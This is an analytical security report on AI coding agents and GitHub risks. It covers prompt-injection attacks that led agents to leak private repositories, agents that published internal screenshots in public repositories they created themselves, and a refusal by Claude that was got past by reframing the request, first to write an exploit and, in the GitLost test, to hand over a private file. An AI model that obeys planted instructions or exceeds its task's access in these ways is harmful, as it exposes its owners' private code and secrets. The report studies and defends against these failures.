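A real attacker would have had to wait for a maintainer or an automatic rule to assign the issue. In *GitLost*, Noma's own account, Levi calls the attacker "unauthenticated", meaning that they need no rights in the organisation, though they still need an ordinary GitHub account to open an issue.

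Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the model refused the request for the private file when it stood alone. The model complied once the researchers added a single linking word, which made the request look like the next part of a task already under way. Expert Insights says the model was Copilot, but the published settings name Claude Opus 4.6, so it is unclear which model refused. Either way, the result resembles Khan's test on Cline's agent, where a harmful request worked because it looked routine.

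### Why read access was enough

The agent had read-only access to the private repository, but it could still expose the contents because it also read text from strangers and could post replies where they would see them. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the software developer Willison (2025) called this combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send the data out the "lethal trifecta". Meta warns against much the same combination in its "Agents Rule of Two", which Microsoft recommends for workflows.

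Answering the issue required much less access than the agent had.

| Where | What the task required | What the agent had |
|---|---|---|
| The public repository | Read access | Read access |
| Private repositories | Nothing | Read access to at least one |
| The issue's comments | One reply | One reply, containing any text |

The permissions in the workflow file covered only read access to the repository that contained it. The agent reached the private repository through a separate, broader token that the researchers had supplied. A maintainer who checked only the workflow file's permissions would have found them suitably narrow.

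Companies can have a good reason to supply such a token. A bug reported in a public app may come from a private service, and an agent that can read both is more likely to find it. But Wing Security points out in *GitLost isn't a bug but it is your problem* that Noma's agent did not need the extra access to respond to issues.

In *GitLost flaw lets attackers trick GitHub AI agent into leaking private repos*, Levi says the problem was a mismatch between where an agent's permissions apply and where its input comes from. A team can fix this either by restricting the token to the public repository or by letting only trusted people's text reach the agent. If the agent needs both access to other repositories and input from untrusted people, mcp.directory recommends that a person approve each public reply before it appears. It also suggests an alert whenever a job reads a repository other than the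 one that started it.

### What GitHub's design covers

GitHub had planned for prompt injection. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), published four months before Noma's demonstration, assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and that it will misuse the channels it is allowed to use. The design separates the agent from both the credentials and the power to make changes:

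1. The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment on the runner. Other containers hold the model's API key and the GitHub token, and a firewall limits which websites the agent can contact.
2. The agent can read from GitHub through a set of tools. To post a comment or open a pull request, it has to save a request.
3. After the agent finishes, filters check that the maintainers allowed that type of request and that there are not too many. They also remove unwanted content, such as links and secrets.
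4. A second AI agent examines the saved requests for leaked secrets, malicious code and other problems, and can stop the run.
5. Separate jobs, each with only the write permission it needs, carry out the approved requests.

This arrangement guards against the thefts of API keys and workflow tokens that Guan and Microsoft demonstrated, because the agent's container is not supposed to hold those credentials. It also prevents a misdirected agent from changing code directly.

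Noma's attack required no stolen credential or forbidden change. The agent never received the GitHub token, but its tools used that token to read the private file. The agent then requested a single comment, which the settings allowed. A filter looking for passwords and tokens would have found none in the README. The second AI agent had a better chance of catching the leak, since GitHub's *Security Architecture* lists scope violations among the problems that agent looks for. According to mcp.directory, this check was active but did not stop the comment.

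It is less clear why another protection failed. According to GitHub's documentation, agents in public repositories by default see only content from owners, members and collaborators, which should have hidden a stranger's issue. The filter applies to content the agent fetches through its tools, so it may miss an issue that the workflow inserts directly into the prompt. Alternatively, the researchers may have posted the test issue from an account the filter allows. In that case, the demonstration would not prove that an outsider's issue could get through under the default settings.

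GitHub also checks the role of whoever starts a workflow. For this trigger, that would normally be the person who assigned the issue, not the person who wrote it.

The documentation acknowledges the larger gap, which is that dividing the work into stages does not protect against "mis-allocation of permissions at credential-minting or configuration time". If a customer supplies a token with too much read access, the later stages will not correct the mistake. They only limit what the agent can do with what it has read, and in Noma's workflow they allowed it to publish any text in a comment.

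In March, GitHub had promised further controls based on whether a repository is public or private. A rule barring agents from posting publicly after reading a private repository would have stopped GitLost. It would also block summaries of private files, which a search for copied text would miss. But it would prevent an agent from using private code to help a member of the public, even if the answer revealed nothing private.

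### A vulnerability or a customer's mistake

Noma presented GitLost as a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. Several developers objected in comments on the test issue, which was still public. They said the researchers had created a token, chosen to give it access to private repositories, and given it to an agent that answered strangers. One quoted GitHub's advice to grant access to as few repositories as possible. Another critic, on the Hacker News forum, compared the setup to running strangers' pull requests in a build job with access to secrets.

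Expert Insights also describes the workflow as misconfigured, but adds that the attack got past a safeguard. Wing Security, which sells software for monitoring agents' permissions, considers GitLost an authorisation problem rather than a bug.

mcp.directory accepts that the researchers chose the broad token but replies that a demonstration has to create the conditions it is testing. What matters, in its view, is how many organisations have given a similar token to an agent that responds to public issues. It suspects that more have done so than security teams have checked, but offers no figures.

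The critics are right about the immediate cause, because the agent could not have read the private file without that token. But this does not settle what GitHub should do. Strangers could steal secrets through `pull_request_target` only when projects used it unsafely, and GitHub still restricted the trigger after repeated attacks. With Agentic Workflows, GitHub supplies both the tools that read private files and the jobs that post the replies, so it is well placed to block the combination by default.

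Noma informed GitHub before publishing. According to mcp.directory, they discussed changing the documentation as the remedy. By about 9 July GitHub had not changed the code or made a public statement, and the flaw had no entry in the public vulnerability database. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that GitHub had not yet documented the problem either. GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, a reference page for customers, does explain that approved outputs may be published automatically and that the settings determine whether anyone reviews them first.

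### The 2025 demonstration with an AI assistant

Researchers had shown a similar leak more than a year earlier. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) describes an attack through GitHub's MCP server, a connector that lets AI assistants read and change repositories. A user with one public repository and several private ones had connected the server to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's assistant for personal computers. The attacker put instructions in an issue in the public repository.

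The attack took effect only when the user asked Claude to look through the open issues. Claude, running the Opus 4 model, read the malicious issue, collected information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public repository. The pull request revealed the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

Invariant said the connector's code was not at fault and GitHub could not solve the problem alone. Any assistant using the connector could combine a stranger's instructions with the user's access. Claude Desktop asked for confirmation before each use of a tool, but Invariant noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking. Invariant recommended limiting the assistant to the repositories it needs, and offered a rule in its own security software that allows only one repository per session. Such a rule would also have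 stopped GitLost, because the agent had to read a second repository.

In October 2025, researchers disclosed another route, a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat known as CamoLeak that could leak private code through images. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) collects news reports of the flaw.

By July 2026, GitHub had put much tighter limits on what an agent could write. Invariant's assistant could open a pull request directly, while Noma's agent could only request one comment, which then went through several automatic checks. But the 2025 attack needed a user to start a conversation and approve the assistant's actions, either individually or in advance. Noma's workflow ran on GitHub's servers and posted its reply without anyone's approval. A person reviewing that reply might have noticed that it made a private file public, although a user who had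 chosen "Always Allow" would not have reviewed it.

### Screenshots made public without an attacker

Agents have also published private material when nobody was trying to mislead them. On 29 September 2026 the security company Glow reported finding more than 13,000 internal images in public repositories, from developers at over 300 organisations. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, puts the number of organisations at 343. Glow's *PixelLeak* says the images were spread across more than 900 repositories and included customers' billing records and unreleased features.

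Every case Glow investigated began with a developer asking an agent to show that a visual change had worked. Reviewers needed before-and-after pictures in the pull request. A person could add them in a browser, but coding agents usually work through the command line. GitHub's command-line tool could not attach images until 1 September 2026, although developers had been asking for this since 2020, according to The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026).

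Saving the images in the private repository did not work either. GitHub fetches the images in a pull request without logging in, so reviewers saw broken images. The agents then put the images in a public repository and linked to them. In 93% of cases, that repository was under an employee's personal account.

Glow reproduced the behaviour by asking Claude Code, running Opus 5, to change the colour of a header in a private Minesweeper project and show the result. The agent worked out that images from a private repository would not display, so it created a new public repository for two screenshots. In the reasoning Glow quotes, the agent considers how to make the screenshots visible to reviewers but not whether other people should be able to see them. In the real cases, the agents ran on several models, which Glow has not named.

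At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent published screenshots of an internal billing screen showing a utility company's records. At a software company, agents working for several engineers began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill, an instruction file that an agent loads and follows. They then uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with descriptions of features that were weeks or months from release.

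These tasks required permission to add a few pictures to one private pull request. The agents used developers' own logins, which could also create public repositories. GitHub's design for Agentic Workflows would have blocked the agents from creating repositories unless a maintainer had approved that as an output, but it does not cover an agent running on an employee's laptop.

The totals are hard to assess because Glow, which sells software for controlling agents, has not published how it found or counted the images. It also has not said whether any outsiders downloaded them. About a third of the affected organisations had developers using gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. People can run gitshot too, so agents may not have made every decision to publish. The software company's uploads alone could make up about 8% of the total, depending on how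 Glow counted recordings.

Companies' usual checks were unlikely to find the images, because security teams monitor the company's GitHub organisation, not employees' personal accounts, and secret scanners check text, not pictures. Glow advises companies to list everyone who has contributed to their private repositories, including former employees, and check those people's public accounts. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, also quotes Glow's advice that security teams, not individual developers, should configure the agents not to work unattended.

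Since GitHub's change on 1 September, agents no longer need a public repository to show reviewers a screenshot. An agent that saved the old method as a skill may keep using it until someone deletes or corrects the skill file.

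## OpenAI, July 2026: reaching internal code through an employee's coding agent

In July 2026, three researchers at the security startup Hacktron AI took over an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account, which included Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They told Codex to open a pull request in OpenAI's main private repository, and it did. They didn't have to mislead the agent with text it would read, as a stranger had to at Cline and in Noma's demonstration, because the agent is meant to obey whoever is logged in.

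The researchers Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini published their account, *Hacking OpenAI*, in September 2026. They reached the repository less than 72 hours after finding a flaw in OpenAI's public help forum. They did not need a stolen GitHub credential or malware on the employee's computer.

### What OpenAI had authorised

OpenAI invites hackers "acting in good faith" to report flaws and pays for some of the reports. Hacktron used this programme, and on 1 September OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500 for the flaw in its own sign-in system. OpenAI commented at the time that testing the forum was "explicitly excluded from our bug bounty program". *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, is therefore only partly right to describe the whole operation as an authorised test.

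OpenAI's comment did not address the researchers' use of an employee's account. They used it a few hours after filing their first report, to show how serious the flaw was.

### From the forum to the repository

Each step on 25 July gave the researchers more access:

1. Between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC, they took control of the forum's server, which another company, Discourse, hosts for OpenAI. They could now act as the forum's administrators and collect the tokens that members received when they signed in.
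2. Members could sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. Because of a mistake in OpenAI's sign-in system, the researchers could use the compromised forum to take over members' ChatGPT and Codex accounts. Some of these members were OpenAI employees, and they did not have to click on anything.
3. One employee had connected Codex to OpenAI's GitHub organisation. Through Codex, the researchers could now reach private repositories.
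4. Between 13:30 and 15:30, they had Codex open one harmless pull request in the repository that contains most of OpenAI's code. Then they stopped testing.

The forum flaw was in a program that decodes uploaded images. The program's developers had corrected the code the year before but had not described the change as a security fix, so Debian, the version of Linux on the forum's server, had not adopted it. The flaw alone would have let an intruder into only the help forum, but the sign-in mistake made it a route to employees' accounts.

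The pull request would have edited a documentation file to add the words "Hacktron AI Team PoC" and links to the researchers' social media accounts, according to 张's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. OpenAI did not accept the change.

Accounts differ on how much the researchers read. Jaiswal and colleagues say they chose a pull request to prove their access without learning anything sensitive, and The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) reports that the researchers did not examine the source code. But 张 writes that the researchers read some files through ChatGPT and stopped when they realised the data might be sensitive. OpenAI's review found "limited" reading of private repository data. Both versions could be partly true. Codex normally copies a repository before it changes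 anything, so OpenAI's logs could show reading even if no researcher looked at the code.

The researchers did not test how much further they could go. People familiar with the repository told the Wall Street Journal that it held "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets", according to *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026). It did not contain model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Nobody has said whether an intruder could have used a branch in that repository to start a build job and request its secrets, as the attacker in the November campaign did elsewhere.

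### What Claude did

The researchers used two of Anthropic's Claude models to attack the forum. On 23 July they asked a special version of Claude Opus 4.8 for vetted security researchers to inspect the image software on a copy of Discourse. It found that the copy lacked certain security fixes, but it could not produce a reliable attack.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the next day. Plumb (2026) reports in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that Claude at first refused to write an attack on a remote server. The researchers then had it attack their own Discourse forum, as an exercise like those in hacking competitions. Four hours later it had control of that forum, and the researchers then broke into OpenAI's forum.

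People did the rest of the planning, choosing OpenAI as the target and guessing that the forum's sign-in might lead to its other services. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, argues that headlines about Claude drew attention away from the sign-in mistake, without which the researchers would not have reached the code. This fairly explains why the breach went so far, but Claude's contribution still affects who can carry out such an attack. Joshua Saxe of Abundant Security, quoted by 张, estimates that until last year only a few thousand people had the skill to find flaws like these.

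### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI confirmed at 22:49 UTC on 25 July that it had fixed the sign-in flaw, about 14 hours after the first report and seven hours after the researchers stopped. It reduced what forum sign-in tokens could do and revoked the affected tokens and sessions, according to 第一财经. Discourse published a security advisory on 28 July and now processes images in a sandbox. Hacktron has since found the same image software in other products, including GitHub Enterprise.

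The breach came two weeks after AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. After the two incidents, OpenAI temporarily moved about a quarter of its production engineers to security work. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the engineers had found and fixed several serious problems. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman warns that AI models make old weaknesses, including "forgotten permissions", easier to find and exploit.

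In November OpenAI raised its highest reward for a reported flaw to $172,000, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). The same week it brought in Hacktron to test the connections between its systems and outside services, according to *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (EconoTimes, 2026).

### Why a connected agent account is a different kind of foothold

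In July, the researchers needed only an employee's ChatGPT account to reach OpenAI's internal code, whereas in May an attacker could reach the company's repositories only after malware had infected two employees' computers. Because people also use ChatGPT for everyday tasks, employees and the team that protects the code may not realize that an account can give access to it.

A Codex account gives access to code on GitHub after its owner logs in to GitHub and approves the connection. Codex can then work there without asking again. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) reports that Codex runs each task in a container on a server, where it copies the repository and identifies itself to GitHub with a short-lived token.

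In March, the research group Phantom Labs made public a Codex flaw that let attackers steal tokens, SiliconANGLE reported. Short-lived tokens are a good defence against that kind of theft, but they are much less useful when an attacker controls the employee's coding-agent account, because each new task comes with a new token. Requiring a second factor to log in to GitHub may not help either, since the employee has already passed that check.

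The same account may be connected to other services. The Express Tribune mentions Slack, a workplace chat service, and Outlook email. An intruder might find passwords in old messages or learn from them which parts of the code matter most, and could ask the agent to do the searching. How much an intruder can reach depends on what each employee has connected, so two people with the same job may expose very different amounts.

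A company that relies on these connections would lose a lot by removing them. In December 2025, Nicholson reported in *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* that more than 92% of OpenAI's technical staff used Codex and that Codex reviewed every internal pull request. Engineers who used it merged about 70% more pull requests, though Nicholson does not say how much of that difference Codex caused. Where nearly everyone works this way, another pull request from Codex is unlikely to look suspicious.

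### One repository for many projects

The researchers reached a monorepo, a single repository that holds the code for many projects. Hacktron's pull request was number 1,186,742. GitHub numbers a repository's pull requests and issues in one sequence, so this number gives a rough idea of how much work goes through the monorepo.

Suppose a company wants to rename a function that twelve of its services use. If each service has its own repository, a developer needs access to all twelve and must open a pull request in each, then merge them in an order that doesn't break anything. In a monorepo, the developer can find every use with one search and change them all in one pull request.

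A monorepo suits coding agents particularly well because an agent can check how other services use the one it is working on, whereas an agent that sees only one service has to guess. But anyone who takes over the agent can see the same code. Erik Avakian of Info-Tech Research Group told Plumb that an agent can locate important code and settings much faster than a human intruder searching by hand. He sees the problem as one identity having broad access to so much in one place, rather than monorepos themselves.

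Separate repositories would have been safer only if the company had also limited which ones each employee could access. In May, GitHub's separate repositories did not stop an attacker who had infected one employee's computer.

### Limits on reading and limits on merging

GitHub gives companies detailed control over who can change code in a monorepo, but very little over who can read parts of it.

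| Control on GitHub | What it applies to | Does it limit reading? | Does it limit merging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for a person or app | The whole repository | Yes | Yes |
| Required review by code owners | Chosen files or directories | No | Yes |
| Branch protection and rulesets | Chosen branches | No | Yes |

According to Plumb, the permissions an administrator gives an app do not limit which directories it can read within a repository. An agent that needs the code for a company's billing page can therefore also read the code for the company's unreleased products if both are in the same repository.

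A company can make people or teams the "code owners" of particular files and require their approval before anyone merges a change to those files. Branch rules can also require the change to pass tests. Under these rules, an intruder who controlled one employee's agent could propose a malicious change but would need someone else to approve it. The rules would not stop the intruder from copying all the code, which may be the greater loss for a company whose code contains valuable research.

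### What a company can change, and at what cost

The easiest fix, which OpenAI made on the first day, was to make the help forum's token work only on the forum. A company can also have employees use a separate account for public forums so that a breach there doesn't affect the account connected to its code, though this adds a login.

Avakian recommends giving agents their own identities, with the narrowest permissions that work, instead of letting them inherit an employee's access. An employee who can read all of the company's code could then have an agent that can read only two repositories. The company would have to manage many more identities, which Grafana's experience with its 280 GitHub apps suggests are easy to lose track of. Some tasks would also fail until somebody granted the agent more access. If the employee's ChatGPT login controlled the agent, an intruder like Hacktron could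 still use it, but would have access to less.

A broker that issues short-lived tokens to whoever controls an account has the same weakness as Codex's connection, so it needs a further check on the person requesting them. A company could require a fresh login with a second factor before an agent opens a sensitive repository. This would interrupt developers and fit badly with agents that work unattended for hours. One Codex run that Nicholson describes took about 12 hours.

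Read-only access by default is simpler. It would have stopped Hacktron's pull request, and it suits agents that answer questions about code or look for bugs. Developers would have to submit the agent's changes themselves, which makes the agent much less convenient. All the code in the repository would also have remained readable, so this default does little for a company worried mainly about theft.

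To limit who can read particular code on GitHub, a company has to move that code into a separate repository. Avakian advises this where two pieces of code "represent genuinely different security or trust boundaries". A company might keep most projects together and move out only its most valuable algorithms and the files that control deployment. A change that affects code on both sides of the split would then need two pull requests, and an agent working on one side could no longer check the other.

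After code moves out of the old monorepo, the monorepo's history still contains it. The company has to either rewrite that history, which disrupts everyone who has a copy, or accept that only code written after the move is separate.

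## How far access reaches and how common the weak settings are

To estimate how far an intruder could get, a company can draw its access as a graph of points joined by arrows. The points are credentials, repositories, workflows and outside systems such as cloud accounts. An arrow from A to B means someone who controls A can read, change or obtain B. A credential's reach is everything its holder can get to by following the arrows.

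The search for a credential's reach starts with the credential, adds everything its arrows point to, and repeats that step from each new point until there is nothing new to add. Each point counts once, however many routes lead to it.

How far access reaches depends heavily on its type, because permission to edit a repository's workflows also gives access to its secrets, and each secret may give access to other resources.

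### One token in a company with 60 repositories

Suppose a company has 60 repositories and an AI agent that answers questions about one of them. If the agent can only read that repository and reply to its issues, a stranger who misleads it can reach only that repository and no secrets.

Now suppose the company also lets the agent edit the repository's workflows so that it can repair broken builds. A misled agent can then obtain the repository's three secrets. Two give access only to minor outside services. The third is a service account's token that can write to 40 repositories, including this one. Those repositories hold 25 more secrets, two of them for production systems. If no approval rule blocks this, the stranger can now reach 40 repositories and 28 secrets.

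The company could replace the service account's token with one that works only on the agent's own repository. This would be enough if the workflow uses the token only to open pull requests there.

| What the agent can do | Repositories reached | Secrets obtained | Production secrets among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one repository and answer its issues | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Also edit workflows, with the broad token stored there | 40 | 28 | 2 |
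| Also edit workflows, with a narrow token stored there | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Changing one token removes 39 repositories and 25 secrets from the agent's reach, including both production secrets. Removing the agent's right to edit workflows would also protect the company against a misled agent, but every other person or program with write access to that repository could still use the broad token. At Trivy, where 33 workflows shared one token, the attacker needed a flaw in only one of them.

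A graph like this can overstate the danger, because it counts an arrow even if a reviewer would probably refuse the request or the token would expire first. It can also leave out routes nobody knew about. Before the attacks on TanStack and Cline, few maintainers would have drawn an arrow from a minor workflow, through the build cache, to the release job.

The zero in the table's first row is also correct only if nobody has left a password in the repository's files. In GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), 32.2% of internal repositories contained at least one such secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones. At that rate, an intruder with read-only access to 40 internal repositories would find secrets in about 13 of them. The internal repositories presumably belong to GitGuardian's customers, who are not a random sample of companies. Intruders do look for these credentials.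 In October 2025, a group copied data from 28,000 repositories on a server that Red Hat's consultants used, and claimed to have used credentials in the files to get into customers' systems.

### Access that an agent inherits

Agents often have access that nobody meant to give them. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent as a combination of a language model, its tools, the environment in which the tools run, and the authority available there. Risk arises when that authority exceeds what the task needs. Sometimes the company has chosen an unnecessarily powerful tool. In other cases the tool is suitable but runs on a machine that already holds cloud keys, which every command the agent runs can use.

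Goel calls build systems privilege amplifiers. An agent in a tightly restricted container may still be able to start a workflow that has production credentials. A list of the agent's own permissions would show that it can start the workflow, but not what the workflow can do.

Goel, who works at Microsoft, tested four such risks in May 2026 with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The agent could read and write files, run shell commands, send web requests and start a pipeline. Each test ran ten times without a defence and ten times with one.

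| Unsafe behaviour | Without a defence | Defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the shell when the file tools were enough | 4 of 10 | Allow only the tools needed | 0 of 10 |
| Following instructions planted in a repository file | 9 of 10 | Filter the file's content | 5 of 10 |
| Exposing secrets stored in the environment | 10 of 10 | Remove the secrets | 0 of 10 |
| Running a pipeline script that sends out secrets | 10 of 10 | Check scripts against a policy | 0 of 10 |

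The weakest defence tried to separate hostile text from useful text. It added almost 54 minutes to the running time because the agent kept retrying when it met filtered content. Removing the secrets added about 23 seconds, and the agent still finished its task.

The experiment shows that these failures can happen but, as Goel acknowledges, not how often they happen in practice. It used one model and four artificial tasks. It may overstate the danger of the shell, because it counted unnecessary use as unsafe even when no secret leaked. It may also overstate how well the defences work, because a defence that failed a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of getting through ten runs without a failure. Real jobs often need some of the access that the experiment took away. An agent that deploys software needs a deployment credential, so Goel suggests giving it a token limited to what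 the requesting user may do.

### Rare failures and repeated tries

A defence that fails rarely may still be inadequate if strangers can try as often as they like. If each malicious issue had a 1% chance of misleading an agent, the chance that at least one of 200 independent tries would succeed is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Goel's content filter failed half the time, so four independent tries would have a 94% chance of at least one success.

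The attacker needs to succeed only once, and the damage then depends on what the agent can access. In the invented company, the stranger would get the same 28 secrets whether the first issue worked or the two-hundredth did.

Real tries are not independent, however. If the attacker sends the same text to the same model 200 times, the model may respond similarly each time. In the GitInject experiments, all five runs of each attack on GitHub had the same result. In the extreme case, a 1% failure rate means that one wording in a hundred always works and the others never do. An attacker who picked one wording at random and repeated it would then have only a 1% chance of ever succeeding. The average number of successes in 200 tries would still be two, but the attacker would get either 200 or none.

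Other kinds of dependence between attempts help the attacker. An attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, as the hackerbot-claw account did in February. Projects also copy workflows from one another, so wording that works on one may work on dozens. But a maintainer who notices an early attempt can turn the agent off before the rest arrive. The 87% figure therefore illustrates the risk of small failure rates but should not be used to predict how a particular attack will turn out.

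### How often a stranger's text reaches a model

In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (May 2026), Wang, Hou and colleagues measured how many public workflows are open to what they call "agentic workflow injection", a flaw in which an outsider's text enters a model's prompt and can then influence what the workflow does.

They began with the actions that GitHub's marketplace lists as AI-assisted and added eight from their own searches, which gave them 1,033 actions with usable descriptions. They then searched GitHub for workflows that use these actions, leaving out forks, and obtained 13,392.

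Only 21 of the 1,033 actions have a setting that checks who is calling. This understates how common protection is, because 301 of the actions do not call a model. Among the other 732, the share is about 3%. The two most popular coding-agent actions, from Anthropic and OpenAI, both have a check, and they account for 5,704 uses in the sample. The count is uncertain because the researchers used a language model to classify the actions. In a sample of 100, the model's answers agreed with the researchers' own in 95.9% of the fields, but a few mistakes about access checks could noticeably change a number as small as 21.

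To find the flaws, the researchers wrote TaintAWI, a program that reads workflows without running them. It marks every field an outsider can fill in, such as an issue's title, and graphs where the text can go within the workflow. It then checks whether anything prevents an outsider from starting the steps along that path.

TaintAWI found a risky path in 881 workflows. In 362 of them, a guard blocked it.

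| Where the effective guard was | Workflows | Share of the 881 |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the action | 306 | 34.7% |
| Only in the workflow | 27 | 3.1% |
| In both | 29 | 3.3% |
| Nowhere | 519 | 58.9% |

Guards built into the actions therefore covered 335 workflows, while maintainers had written effective guards for only 56. Most maintainers seem to rely on whatever the action provides. Wang and colleagues conclude that actions should keep strangers out unless a maintainer lets them in.

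The researchers reviewed all 519 unguarded workflows by hand and judged 496 of them exploitable, a precision of 95.6%. Those 496 are about 3.7% of the workflows in the sample. Only 103 of them put a stranger's text into the prompt of an agent with tools. In 419, the danger came from a later step that used the model's answer. Both counts include the 26 workflows that had both problems.

In one of Google's example workflows for its Gemini agent, the model returned an issue number and the labels to apply. The next step checked the labels but not the number, so a hostile issue could change the labels on a different issue through the model's answer. More than 100 other workflows used the example or a close variant before Google corrected it.

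A GitHub template had a more serious flaw. It asked a model to summarise each new issue, then inserted the summary directly into a shell command, as Nx's workflow had done with pull request titles. GitHub fixed the template in late February 2026, but 93 of the 519 workflows still used the old version. Attacks on those 93 projects would be far from independent because the projects all share the same flaw.

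The template uses ai-inference, a GitHub action that sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer. The action does not check who calls it, and it appeared in 393 of the 496 exploitable cases. The sample contained 795 workflows that used it, so about half were exploitable. Claude Code Action, which by default responds only to people with write access, was exploitable in 13 of 5,212 workflows. People use the two actions for different jobs, so the default cannot explain the whole difference.

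"Exploitable" means that a stranger's text can reach the model or a later command. The study did not measure how often a model would obey the text, and in GitInject several newer models refused most such requests. The 496 cases therefore overstate how many attacks would succeed on a given day. Some of the workflows may also be inactive. The researchers prioritized 187 of the 343 previously unreported flaws because their repositories had either a star from another user or a successful workflow run. The repositories with the other 156 apparently had neither. By the time of publication, maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases.

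The study also missed some flaws. The researchers ran four other scanners on the same workflows, checked 400 alerts that TaintAWI had not raised, and found that 13 were real. The four scanners raised more than 5,000 such alerts in all, so the same rate would imply up to about 190 missed cases, or fewer if the scanners often flagged the same workflows. This estimate excludes flaws that every scanner missed.

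The sample is also limited to public repositories, and the search would not have found a workflow that starts an agent with a plain command instead of an action. TaintAWI probably misses agents that fetch an issue themselves, because no text passes from the event into the prompt. The paper recommends this arrangement, in which the workflow gives the agent only the issue's number and a restricted way to look it up. The restriction may limit what else the agent does, but the agent still reads whatever the stranger wrote.

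### What workflow scanners find and miss

Maintainers can check their workflows with many free scanners, but the results depend heavily on which one they pick. Fares and colleagues, whose comparison first appeared in January 2026, started with 30 scanners and kept nine that they could run locally. In the revised version, they ran these on 2,722 workflows from 388 popular repositories belonging to nine large technology companies.

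Two scanners that look for much the same weaknesses, poutine and zizmor, gave very different totals. In the category that includes poisoned caches and altered build files, poutine reported 125 and zizmor reported 3,620. Poutine looks for a few specific dangerous combinations, while zizmor also reports settings that might be a problem in some circumstances. An estimate of how common these weaknesses are, if based on a single scanner, would therefore depend mostly on that scanner's definition of them.

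To check the scanners' reports, two of the researchers labelled 54 of the workflows by hand, and a third settled disagreements. They found 448 weaknesses, and 50 of the 54 workflows had at least one. They calculated each scanner's precision, the share of its reports that were correct, and its recall, the share of the real weaknesses it found.

| Weaknesses compared | Scanner | Precision | Recall |
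|---|---|---|---|
| Seven kinds that poutine and zizmor both cover | poutine | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| | zizmor | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Actions and other dependencies not pinned to fixed content | frizbee | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| | scorecard | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| | zizmor | 1.00 | 0.14 |

Zizmor, which Grafana adopted after it was attacked in 2025, found more than half of the weaknesses in the seven shared categories, but about three in four of its reports in those categories were wrong. Poutine raised fewer false alarms but missed nearly nine in ten weaknesses (a recall of 0.11). Fares and colleagues recommend poutine in a basic set with actionlint, which mainly finds mistakes in how a workflow is written. That choice suits a team that would ignore a tool with many false alarms, but a clean result from poutine is weak evidence that a workflow is safe.

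Fifty of the 54 workflows had a weakness, but 330 of the 448 weaknesses were unpinned dependencies, which become dangerous only if someone takes over the dependency. Another 29 were workflows without a security-testing tool, although a project may run such a tool from a different workflow. The sample contained only four cases of exposed secrets and three dangerous uses of privileged triggers, the weakness that let attackers into TanStack and Trivy. The accuracy figures for these serious weaknesses are therefore based on very few examples. Semgrep, for instance, found one of the three trigger problems.

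The results may not apply to smaller projects, since large companies probably have stricter rules. The scanner versions date from June 2025 or earlier, so newer releases may do better on the same workflows. The scanners mostly check the actions that a workflow names directly, so they can miss an unpinned action inside another action, as in older versions of trivy-action.

Fares and colleagues cite a much larger study on excessive permissions by Koishybayev and colleagues, who examined 447,000 workflows and found that 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. That study dates from 2022, before GitHub made read-only workflow tokens the default for new repositories, so the share is probably lower now.

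### How many credentials are already exposed

An attacker may not need a weak workflow if a working credential is already public. The newest large count is in Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (29 September 2026). The company searched a copy of 224 million public repositories that others had collected to train language models. In July 2026 it tried each credential it found with the service that had issued it, and 543,699 different credentials still worked, roughly one for every 400 repositories.

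Half of the working credentials had been public for more than 784 days, and the oldest dated from 2009. About 200,000 of them had appeared after February 2024, when GitHub began blocking recognisable secrets in public pushes by default. The block roughly halves how often the types it recognises become public. But 51.8% of the working credentials were of types it does not stop by default, such as database connection strings.

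The count omits private repositories, and because the copy contains only each repository's default branch as it stood in August 2025 or earlier, it also omits deleted files, other branches and earlier versions. But a working credential is not always dangerous. Some Google keys are meant to appear in web pages, for example to display a map, and they have the same format as keys that let a thief run up a bill for an AI model.

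Truffle Security also reports that working credentials rose from 3.72 per million files last changed in 2014 to 11.62 per million last changed in 2025. Part of this increase may come from counting only credentials that still work, because owners have had far more time to revoke those from 2014 than those from 2025.

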